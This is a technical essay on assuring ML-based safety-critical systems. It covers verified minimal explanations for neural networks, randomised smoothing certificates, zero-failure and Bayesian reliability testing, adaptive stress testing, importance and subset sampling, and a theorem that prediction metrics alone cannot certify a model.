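2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the output stays the same when this feature varies together with all those already freed.
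3. Free the feature if the verifier proves this, and keep it if the verifier finds a counterexample.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

One turn is enough. Freeing more features later only enlarges the region, so a counterexample that kept a feature in the explanation remains valid.

Suppose a classifier outputs yes when 3a + 2b + c is at least 4, where each feature is 0 or 1. The input is (1, 1, 1), which scores 6.

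| Feature tried | Already free | Lowest possible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | none | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | free c |
| b | c | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | keep b |
| a | c | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | keep a |

The explanation is {a, b}, because the classifier outputs yes whenever a and b are both 1. If we try freeing b first, the lowest score is 4, so b can be freed. Then c has to stay fixed, and the explanation is {a, c}. Both explanations are correct, so anyone who reads {a, b} as the only reason for the output misses {a, c}.

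Features b and c can each be freed alone, but not together. An algorithm therefore can't test features separately and free all those that pass, as *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out. It can, however, keep several features at once, because any feature that changes the output when varied alone, as a does, belongs to every explanation.

An explanation is *minimal* if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee, and *minimum* if no other explanation has fewer features. Both explanations above are minimal and minimum. If the rule is instead that 2*a* + *b* + *c* must be at least 2, then {*a*} and {*b*, *c*} are both minimal, but only {*a*} is minimum. The deletion algorithm finds {*b*, *c*} if it tries removing *a* first. It always returns a minimal explanation, but the size of that explanation can depend on the order in which it tries to remove features.

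A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can change the output if they vary while the rest stay fixed. In the original example, these sets are {a} and {b, c}. Every abductive explanation contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, since otherwise a whole contrastive set would be free to vary and could change the output. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls this relationship a duality, because the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Algorithms can use this duality to search for the smallest explanation. Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI*, applies such a search to text classifiers, with a penalty for including each word. She calls the results *optimal robust explanations*.

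### From 20 ReLUs to 230,000

Explaining a model's output for a 784-pixel image can require 784 verification queries. Proving that the explanation is minimal also requires a counterexample for every pixel it keeps. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports that researchers can compute optimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, where "optimal" means minimal, not smallest.

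The FaVeX algorithm tests pixels in batches until a single pixel fails, then tests the rest one at a time. It also reuses work from earlier queries and starts each search for a counterexample where the last one ended. On a digit classifier with 20 ReLUs, with ε set to 0.1, it took 21 seconds per image, compared with 183 seconds for testing every pixel separately. The explanations contained 71 pixels on average.

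On larger networks, many queries time out. When a query about a pixel times out, the algorithm has to keep that pixel. It may be irrelevant, but freeing it might be unsafe. De Palma and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanations was there because of a timeout.

They therefore propose *verifier-optimal* explanations, which divide the features into three groups. The verifier proves that the *invariants* can vary together, finds counterexamples for the *counterfactuals*, and times out on the *unknowns*. After a timeout, the algorithm keeps varying the unknown feature in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, and holding both fixed still guarantees the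 output.

| Images | Kind of explanation | Pixels in it | Pixels with a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.25 | standard | 452 | 0 | 4.0 hours |
| Digits, ε = 0.25 | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | standard | 731 | 0 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 1.8 hours |

These are averages over only three images per dataset, and the networks had undergone certified training, which makes verification easier. The new explanations are no smaller, but they separate pixels that the verifier showed could be exploited to change the model's output from pixels for which it was inconclusive.

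A counterexample means less in the verifier-optimal method than in the deletion algorithm, because it may rely on changes to the unknown features. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features from breast-cancer records. The standard method proved that the eighth feature could vary freely. The verifier-optimal method found a counterexample for it, because it was also varying the seventh feature, on which the verifier had timed out. It therefore labels the eighth feature a "counterfactual" even though a valid explanation exists without that feature.

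### Freeing many features at once

Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, uses linear bounds to free features in batches, which means letting them vary without changing the model's decision. Suppose an input to the classifier 3a + 2b + c scores 2 points more than it needs to keep its class. Letting a vary can lower the score by up to 3 points, b by up to 2 and c by up to 1. A set of features can be freed if together they can lower the score by at most 2 points, so b or c can be freed, but not both. For a yes-or-no model of this kind, starting with the features that can lower the score least gives the smallest explanation.

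The effect of freeing each feature can be calculated exactly here because the model is a weighted sum. In a deep network it can only be bounded, and the bounds are loose when many features vary at once. FAME therefore computes bounds that assume only a limited number of features change. It frees a batch of features, recomputes the bounds, and repeats until it can free no more, then tests the remaining features individually. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to the bounds, so a more exact verifier might free more features.

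Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an existing tool that uses an exact verifier, on four small networks that classify digits or traffic signs:

| Network | Features kept, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX+ | Features kept, FAME | Time, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
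| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks. The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but they were larger for the fully connected sign network. FAME could find smaller explanations on the other networks because VeriX+ looks for a minimal explanation, meaning one from which no feature can be removed, and this is not necessarily the smallest possible.

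On ResNet-2B, a deeper network, VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, while FAME finished on every image it processed. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image. It is unclear how many pixels FAME freed on average. The paper reports 476 of 1,024 after the main stage but 241 for the full procedure, although the final stage should only free more. With either figure, the explanation still includes more than half the image.

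Some models are much easier to explain because of how they are built. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of separate small networks, each with one input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) verifies these small networks individually, which reduces the number of queries from exponential in the number of features to logarithmic. The method requires choosing this architecture before training, so it doesn't help with an existing network of another type.

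### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues instead reduce the computation each query needs. They merge neurons that behave similarly and add error bounds, so that the outputs of the smaller network always enclose those of the original. Any explanation they prove for the smaller network therefore holds for the original. If a proof fails, they run the counterexample through the original network. If it changes the output there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, they restore some of the merged neurons and try again, starting with 10 per cent of the neurons and adding 10 per cent each time.

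| Images | ε | Time, full network | Time, with merging | Pixels kept at time limit, full network | Pixels kept at time limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively. Without a limit, both methods reach the same explanation, so merging only saves time.

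The ranges in these experiments are very small. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The region then contains no other image that such a file could store, so the proof has almost no practical use for that network.

The same experiments show why a proof can still be worth the time. Anchors and SIS, which are faster or simpler, also look for a sufficient set of features but only test it on samples. Bassan and colleagues checked both methods' explanations on 100 images per dataset. Those from Anchors were sufficient for 25 per cent of digits, 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 17 per cent of traffic signs, and SIS did worse on all three. Some failures are expected because these methods aim for explanations that usually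 hold, but a reader who took them as guarantees would usually be wrong. Falconmore uses a verifier to repair Anchors explanations by adding the fewest words that make them sufficient.

### Whether people can use the result

An explanation with 457 pixels is hard to use even if it is correct. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) distinguishes a formal justification from an explanation, and notes that even a linear model with hundreds of factors would explain little to a person. However, Miller's items can be meaningful groups, and a group of pixels may form a recognisable stroke. In one of De Palma and colleagues' examples, the pixels with counterexamples suggest how the digit could turn into another.

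Explanations built from larger units, such as visual concepts, may help people more. In a user study in *Beyond Attribution* (2024), participants saw an image, a model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted whether the model would give new images the same label. Their precision was 8.1 per cent higher when the explanation gave sufficient conditions made of visual concepts than when it gave attributions for concepts. Those conditions came without proofs, and a verifier could check them only if someone defined exactly which images contain each concept.

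Explanations of text classifiers are easier to read because the features are words. Falconmore uses her explanations to debug classifiers and look for bias. She can add constraints that force chosen words into or out of an explanation. If no explanation exists without a certain word, replacing that word alone with an allowed substitute can change the output. This proves that the model depends on the word for that text. Her explanations grew as she allowed wider substitutions, and some searches hit a two-hour limit.

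### One input at a time

An abductive explanation guarantees that the output stays the same, but the output may be wrong. If a model misses a pedestrian, the explanation describes a set of images on which the model makes the same mistake. This helps in investigating the failure because it shows which changes would not have prevented it.

The guarantee also covers only inputs that share the fixed features of one original input, so a collection of explanations is a poor way to map a failure envelope. Fog and a dirty lens, for example, can each lower braking model A's signal by up to 0.3. On a clear reading with a clean lens, {fog} and {lens} are both explanations, because the car brakes whenever the air is clear or the lens is clean. They don't cover light fog with a slightly dirty lens, although A brakes there too. A's actual limit is a combined loss of 0.5, so it brakes in about 94 per cent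 of the square of possible combinations, while the two explanations cover only two edges of that square.

Explanations from other starting points would each add a line across the square, but no finite number of lines would fill it. A verifier can prove more with one direct query. If fog lowers the signal by at most 0.2 and dirt by at most 0.3, the signal never falls below 0.5, so A brakes under every combination in that range.

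## Estimating tolerances and failure rates by sampling

A verifier needs a complete formula for the model and its surroundings, and the calculation may still take too long. Engineers can instead run the system many times and draw statistical conclusions from the results. The simplest method is a *parameter sweep*, in which they change an operating condition in regular steps and measure the failure rate at each step.

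### Sweeping one condition, then two

Suppose, as before, that each level of fog lowers braking model A's signal by 0.1 and that A needs a signal of 0.5. Each level of dirt on the lens now lowers the signal by the same amount, and the sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The failure rate must not exceed 0.1 per cent. With a clean lens, A fails 0.003 per cent of the time at fog level 3, 2.3 per cent at level 4 and 50 per cent at level 5. The rate reaches the limit at about level 3.5. A sweep over dirt levels in clear air gives the same figure.

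An engineer with only these two sweeps might approve level 3 of both, but a joint sweep rules that out:

| | Dirt 0 | Dirt 1 | Dirt 2 | Dirt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 0 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.003% |
| Fog 1 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Fog 2 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Fog 3 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% | 98% |

The failure envelope runs diagonally across the table, between the combinations whose levels add up to 3 and those that add up to 4.

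We can calculate these rates because model A is so simple. For a real system, engineers have to measure each rate, and it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testing two conditions at ten levels each requires 100 combinations, or 300,000 runs. Testing six conditions requires a million combinations and three billion runs, which would take 95 years at one run per second. Even then, the system could fail in a narrow range of conditions between two of the tested levels.

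Random sampling avoids the grid by drawing a value for every condition in each run. The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate and the required precision, but not on the number of conditions. However, random sampling alone can't prove a tolerance.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* obtains a tolerance from random samples by changing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. They define a smoothed classifier g, which outputs the class that f most often assigns to copies of the input with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The noise has standard deviation σ. If f assigns that class to the noisy copies with probability p, and p is more than ½, then g's output stays the same for every change smaller than

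R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. The measure is straight-line distance. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is 0.58.

The proof works because moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how far p can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that in the worst case the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the probability is still at least 0.87 when d = 0.3, and it can't fall to ½, where another class could win, until d reaches 0.58.

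A radius of 0.58 lets one pixel value change by 148 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 values change by fewer than 5 levels each. Like other tolerances for pixel changes, it covers little of the change that fog or a turned camera makes to an image.

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues run f on 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 more to obtain a lower confidence bound on p, which they put into the formula. If the bound is ½ or less, the procedure gives no certificate. They set the permitted error α to 0.001, so for any one image the procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a radius within which g's output can change. A proof from a correct verifier has no such chance of error.

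The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same class, p might be slightly below 1. A class with probability p would win all n times with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the largest radii that anyone could certify are:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p if all agree | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
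| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Taking a thousand times as many samples therefore makes the radius about two and a half times as large. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 images of a standard ImageNet test set in this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. But the method makes no assumptions about the network's architecture. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that process both images and text, and analyses how the radius shrinks with fewer samples.

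The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier. Suppose a fault stops model A from braking when the signal is between 0.98 and 0.99. Its tolerance at the clean reading of 1 is then only 0.01. If we smooth this faulty model with σ = 0.25, about 96 per cent of noisy readings still lead it to brake, so the smoothed model has a certified radius of about 0.44. A car that runs the smoothed model will therefore brake at 0.985, but one that runs the original model won't.

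A system has to classify many noisy copies of its input for every decision to benefit from the certificate. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per image, which took 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images because the vote was too close, but on only 1 per cent when they used 10,000. Noise also makes images harder to classify. Their network for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of images correctly and had certificates at that radius for 49 per cent. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

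### The zero-failure rule

The calculation that caps the radius also shows how much a failure-free test can establish. If a system fails with probability P on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. A system that passes could still have any value of P, but we can reject those that would have made a pass very unlikely. At 95 per cent confidence, the largest value we can't reject is the one for which

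(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − P) = −3.00. For small P, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so

P ≈ 3/n

To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 trials, a system therefore has to pass about 30,000 trials in a row. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, it has to run without failure for about three billion hours, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/P trials to about 4.7/P, so the first claim would then take about 47,000 trials.

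The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, and that somebody notices every failure. Its result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of 30,000 trials took place in fog, those 300 support only the claim that the failure rate in fog is at most 1 per cent, a limit a hundred times higher than the overall one. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates separate failure probabilities for different situations.

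Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to flight control. They considered a system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure, and such systems are so expensive that tests rarely use more than ten copies.

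They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would alone take 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs rarely, but it helps less with a flight controller, which handles about ten inputs a second. Somebody also has to check whether each output was right.

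*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, gives the best-known version for cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles would suffice.

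In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones objected that the fleet of 100 cars was arbitrary, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough to begin mass operation, and that putting 100,000 cars on public roads presupposes that it is. He agreed that it is normally wrong to assume the system and environment don't change, but thought the calculation useful because many safety claims fail even on this generous assumption.

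### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule does not use what engineers knew before the test. Its 95 per cent confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, not that this system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit. Bayesian methods calculate the probability that the system meets the limit, but they need a prior, which specifies how probable each failure rate was before the test. If the test produces few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the conclusion.

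Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this danger with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90 per cent confident the vehicle meets a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

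Here the worst prior puts the remaining 10 per cent on a death rate only just above the limit, since that is the hardest kind of bad vehicle to detect. Let L be the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε the design goal, a hundredth of L. After n miles without a death,

odds that the vehicle is good = earlier odds × e^((L − ε)n)

Prior evidence can shorten or lengthen a test. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Raising the odds by that factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles.

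The same prior requires many more miles once failures occur. For a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet with one death would have to drive 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all death rates alike. After a software update, the mileage required depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Once the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed, the new one needs another 19 million if she is 99 per cent sure and 170 million if she is 80 per cent sure. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged vehicle to a new city.

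These results depend on the original confidence being justified, and a developer has an interest in claiming 90 per cent. Strigini acknowledges that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it. His example is his earlier work with Bev Littlewood on airliners, in which test flying added almost no support to a claim of one accident per billion hours.

Incomplete test records can also mislead an assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without recording their type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. Recording the type is hard because, when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work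 out whether there would have been one without the braking.

### Searching for a likely failure

Most random tests of a good system end without a failure, so *adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for failures. At each time step, the algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or another driver's movements, and learns from the outcome. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Some failure is nearly always possible, for example if an oncoming car swerves at the last moment, so they want failures that could plausibly happen.

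The reward steers the search toward likely failures. Each step adds the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance, and a run that ends without a failure receives a penalty, which can depend on how close the run came to failing. Suppose a car crashes if model B misses an obstacle in three readings in a row, and sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Model B needs a signal of 0.90, so all three readings must be at least two standard deviations too low. Random sampling would produce this about once in 85,000 attempts. Three readings that are four standard deviations too low would also cause the crash, but their probability density is 66 million times lower, so the search gets a much higher reward for the smaller errors.

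Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and told its developers about the near collisions they found. They also searched for encounters in which the new system failed but its predecessor did not. The method can work even when the simulator's internal state is hidden. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the search can choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators instead of setting each disturbance directly.

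Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the approach in simulation on a commercial self-driving truck's software. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared random sampling with adaptive stress testing and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far and samples more noise from it.

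| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

The searches do save test runs, but fewer than the last 300 runs suggest, because each search first needed training runs and the researchers had also tried 15 combinations of settings for adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each. Still, random sampling found nothing in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing was already causing collisions in most of its training runs.

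None of the percentages is the truck's failure rate. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of runs because it had learned to choose noise that causes collisions. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which supports a collision probability of at most 0.15 per cent under the assumed noise, and the other two rows are compatible with that. Diffusion-based sampling produced only nine collisions, but they involved much more likely noise than those from adaptive stress testing, so they may be more important to fix. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

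### From one failure to a map

Finding one failure doesn't show how large the failure set is or how many separate parts it has. Adaptive stress testing is especially likely to keep finding variations of the same failure, because it learns to repeat whatever earned a good reward. Warner and colleagues sorted the collisions it found into three groups by common patterns in the noise, then used the average pattern of each group to reproduce the collisions. Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. When they moved the cut-in point by five metres in either direction, the trained search still caused a collision in every run. The weakness therefore extends beyond the original scenario, but the test doesn't show where it ends.

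Other methods look for the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to predict where that boundary lies. They place most new runs near the predicted boundary or where the prediction is very uncertain, and pick the rest at random in case the model has missed a region. They then draw a shape around the predicted failures.

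This takes far fewer runs than a grid, because it mostly skips conditions that are obviously safe or hopeless. It worked well for a car following another, where the failures occupied a small region at the edge of the supposedly safe starting conditions. For a small drone with 12 state variables, the map missed some of the failures.

### Importance sampling

A map of failures shows which conditions are dangerous but not how often the system will fail in use. Counting failures from a targeted test would exaggerate the rate. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each run a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in real use and q(x) their probability in the test. The estimate from n runs is

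P_fail ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test can produce every failure that real use can.

Suppose freezing fog occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, and a car fails on a fifth of those trips and never otherwise. The true failure probability is 0.0002, so 1,000 ordinary trips would probably contain no failure at all. Now suppose engineers simulate freezing fog in half of 1,000 runs. About 100 of these 500 runs fail. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

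100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002

The standard error is just under a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 runs to match that precision.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the engineers have misjudged where failures occur. Suppose the car also fails on 1 ordinary trip in 10,000, which raises the true probability to about 0.0003. The 500 ordinary runs will usually contain no such failure, and the estimate will then be about a third too low. In the rare test that contains one, that failure has a weight of 1.998 and adds about 0.002 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the failures in fog together. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of language models, warns that an estimate can be badly wrong in this way even when the test produces plenty of failures.

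Dietrich and colleagues limit the weights with a *defensive mixture*. They draw a share *a* of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal use, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *a*). In the freezing-fog example, a half-and-half mixture keeps every weight below 2. This limit lets them calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence, as well as an estimate.

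On the car-following problem, where the true failure probability was about 0.00845, the gap between their upper bound and the true value shrank roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of runs. With ordinary sampling, it shrank as 1/√n. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many runs with their method and about a hundred times as many with ordinary sampling. The gain was small for the drone. With a million runs each, their bound was 0.0138 and the ordinary sampling bound was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. Failures there were not very rare, and the map was incomplete, so targeting it helped less.

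Much recent work concerns how to choose q. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to locate the failures. The cross-entropy method starts with milder events and adjusts q in stages as the events become rarer. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the method's estimates become less stable when the failures lie in several separate regions.

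### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* also works through milder events, but it multiplies probabilities instead of weighting runs. For a car, the events might be coming within 10 metres of an obstacle, then within 5 metres, then hitting it. Each event contains the next, so

P(collision) = P(within 10 m) × P(within 5 m, given within 10 m) × P(collision, given within 5 m)

If each factor is 0.1, the collision probability is 0.001, but no stage has to estimate a probability below 0.1. The first stage uses ordinary random runs. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's runs that came close enough, makes small random changes to their conditions, and keeps the changed runs that still come close enough.

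For a failure probability of one in a million, six such stages of 1,000 runs would give a standard error of about 23 per cent of that probability if the runs were independent. Ordinary sampling would need over 18 million runs for the same precision. The runs within a stage are variations on one another, so the real error is larger, but the staged method still needs far fewer runs than ordinary sampling.

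The method assumes that near misses lead towards collisions. If most near misses come from cars cutting in, but most collisions come from a sensor fault that gives no warning, the early stages could discard the runs that would lead to sensor-fault collisions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several ways.

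### Dependence on the simulator

All these savings come from simulation, so the results are only as accurate as the simulator. In Dietrich and colleagues' car-following experiment, the starting conditions were safe if the car behind braked at 8 metres per second squared. When the researchers simulated a car that braked at only 3, the collision probability was 0.845 per cent. Simulating the car with the original braking rate would have produced no collisions, regardless of the number of runs.

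The probabilities assigned to the conditions matter just as much. If freezing fog turns out to be more common than assumed, engineers can correct the estimate by recalculating the weights, without new runs. This doesn't work for conditions missing from the simulation. DNV's article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* presents the resulting guarantee as conditional on both the simulator and the assumed distribution of conditions. DNV certifies industrial systems, and its staff helped develop Dietrich and colleagues' method.

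Warner and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, the truck's sensor noise. They modeled it as random errors that grow with distance and are as large as the sensor's specification permits, and argued that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. This is reasonable for errors that vary randomly from moment to moment. But a misaligned sensor might be wrong by the same small amount all the time, which is extremely unlikely under their noise model.

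Engineers can check a simulated failure by recreating its conditions on a test track, but confirming an estimate of one failure in a million trips would take about three million trips on the road without a failure. For the estimate, they have to rely on evidence that the simulator is accurate, including in the unusual conditions where the failures occur and real data are usually scarcest.

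## What a model's internals add to testing

A test cannot show how a model responds to changes in an input that stays the same throughout the test. If engineers test a car only in dry weather, its rain sensor reads zero on every run, and the results don't depend on how the model would handle any other reading. Someone who read the model's weights might notice a fault in how it uses the sensor before anybody drove the car in rain. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, proves a formal version of this observation and concludes that measuring how well a model predicts cannot replace examining how it reaches its predictions.

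### The separation theorem

Suppose braking model A also receives a rain signal v, which is 0 in dry weather and 1 in rain, and ignores it. Model D is the same except that rain lowers its score:

- A(x, v) = relu(x)
- D(x, v) = relu(x) − 2v

On a clear reading in dry weather, both models score 1 and brake. In rain, A still scores 1, but D scores −1 and does not brake.

The theorem is about *prediction-side certificates*, quantities that depend only on the inputs, correct labels and model outputs in the certification data. They include accuracy, calibration (whether a model that reports 80 per cent confidence is right 80 per cent of the time) and coverage (how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one). If all the certification data come from dry weather, A and D always give the same output, so every prediction-side certificate is the same for both.

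The theorem separates the models by their *explanation fidelity*. A model's profile lists the average absolute gradient for each input. A's profile is (1, 0) and D's is (1, 2). Fidelity is the cosine of the angle between a model's profile and a reference model's. With A as the reference, A has a fidelity of 1 and D has a fidelity of 1/√5, or about 0.45. A larger weight on rain would bring D's fidelity closer to 0.

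The theorem states that for any fidelity gap below 1 and any accuracy gap below ½, there are two models with identical prediction-side certificates whose fidelity and accuracy in use differ by at least those amounts. The proof uses the same construction as models A and D. Shakhovska and colleagues also checked the result numerically on a synthetic problem with 12 features, by giving one model a large weight on a column of zeros. Both models had 82.4 per cent accuracy and 88.2 per cent coverage. When the column took nonzero values, the altered model's accuracy fell to 40.9 per cent.

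Any test that uses only samples from the certification data is therefore equally likely to reject either model. If it wrongly rejects A 5 per cent of the time, it also rejects D only 5 per cent of the time, no matter how many dry runs it includes.

Real channels are seldom exactly zero, so a second theorem covers channels that vary only slightly, with a variance of at most ε². As ε approaches zero, the difference between the two models' certificates does too, but the fidelity gap remains. In the numerical check, coverage differed by less than 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, and the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4.

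This version is weaker, because enough data can reveal a small difference. If it rains on 1 test run in 1,000, about 3,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing model D fail at least once. That failure would stand out because A never fails on clear readings, whereas one more error would go unnoticed in a model that already gets 18 per cent of cases wrong.

### Looking outside the certification data

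An engineer who sets v to 1 and runs model D once will find the failure without seeing D's weights. If the model outputs its score, the engineer can also estimate the gradient without access to internals, because raising v from 0 to 0.01 lowers D's score from 1 to 0.98. The theorem therefore shows the limits of a fixed dataset, not of studying outputs in general.

Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the certification data. They still conclude that, under its constraints, nobody can certify a model against such failures through a vendor's interface alone, and that certification requires access to the internals. Those constraints don't apply to an auditor who can choose her own queries.

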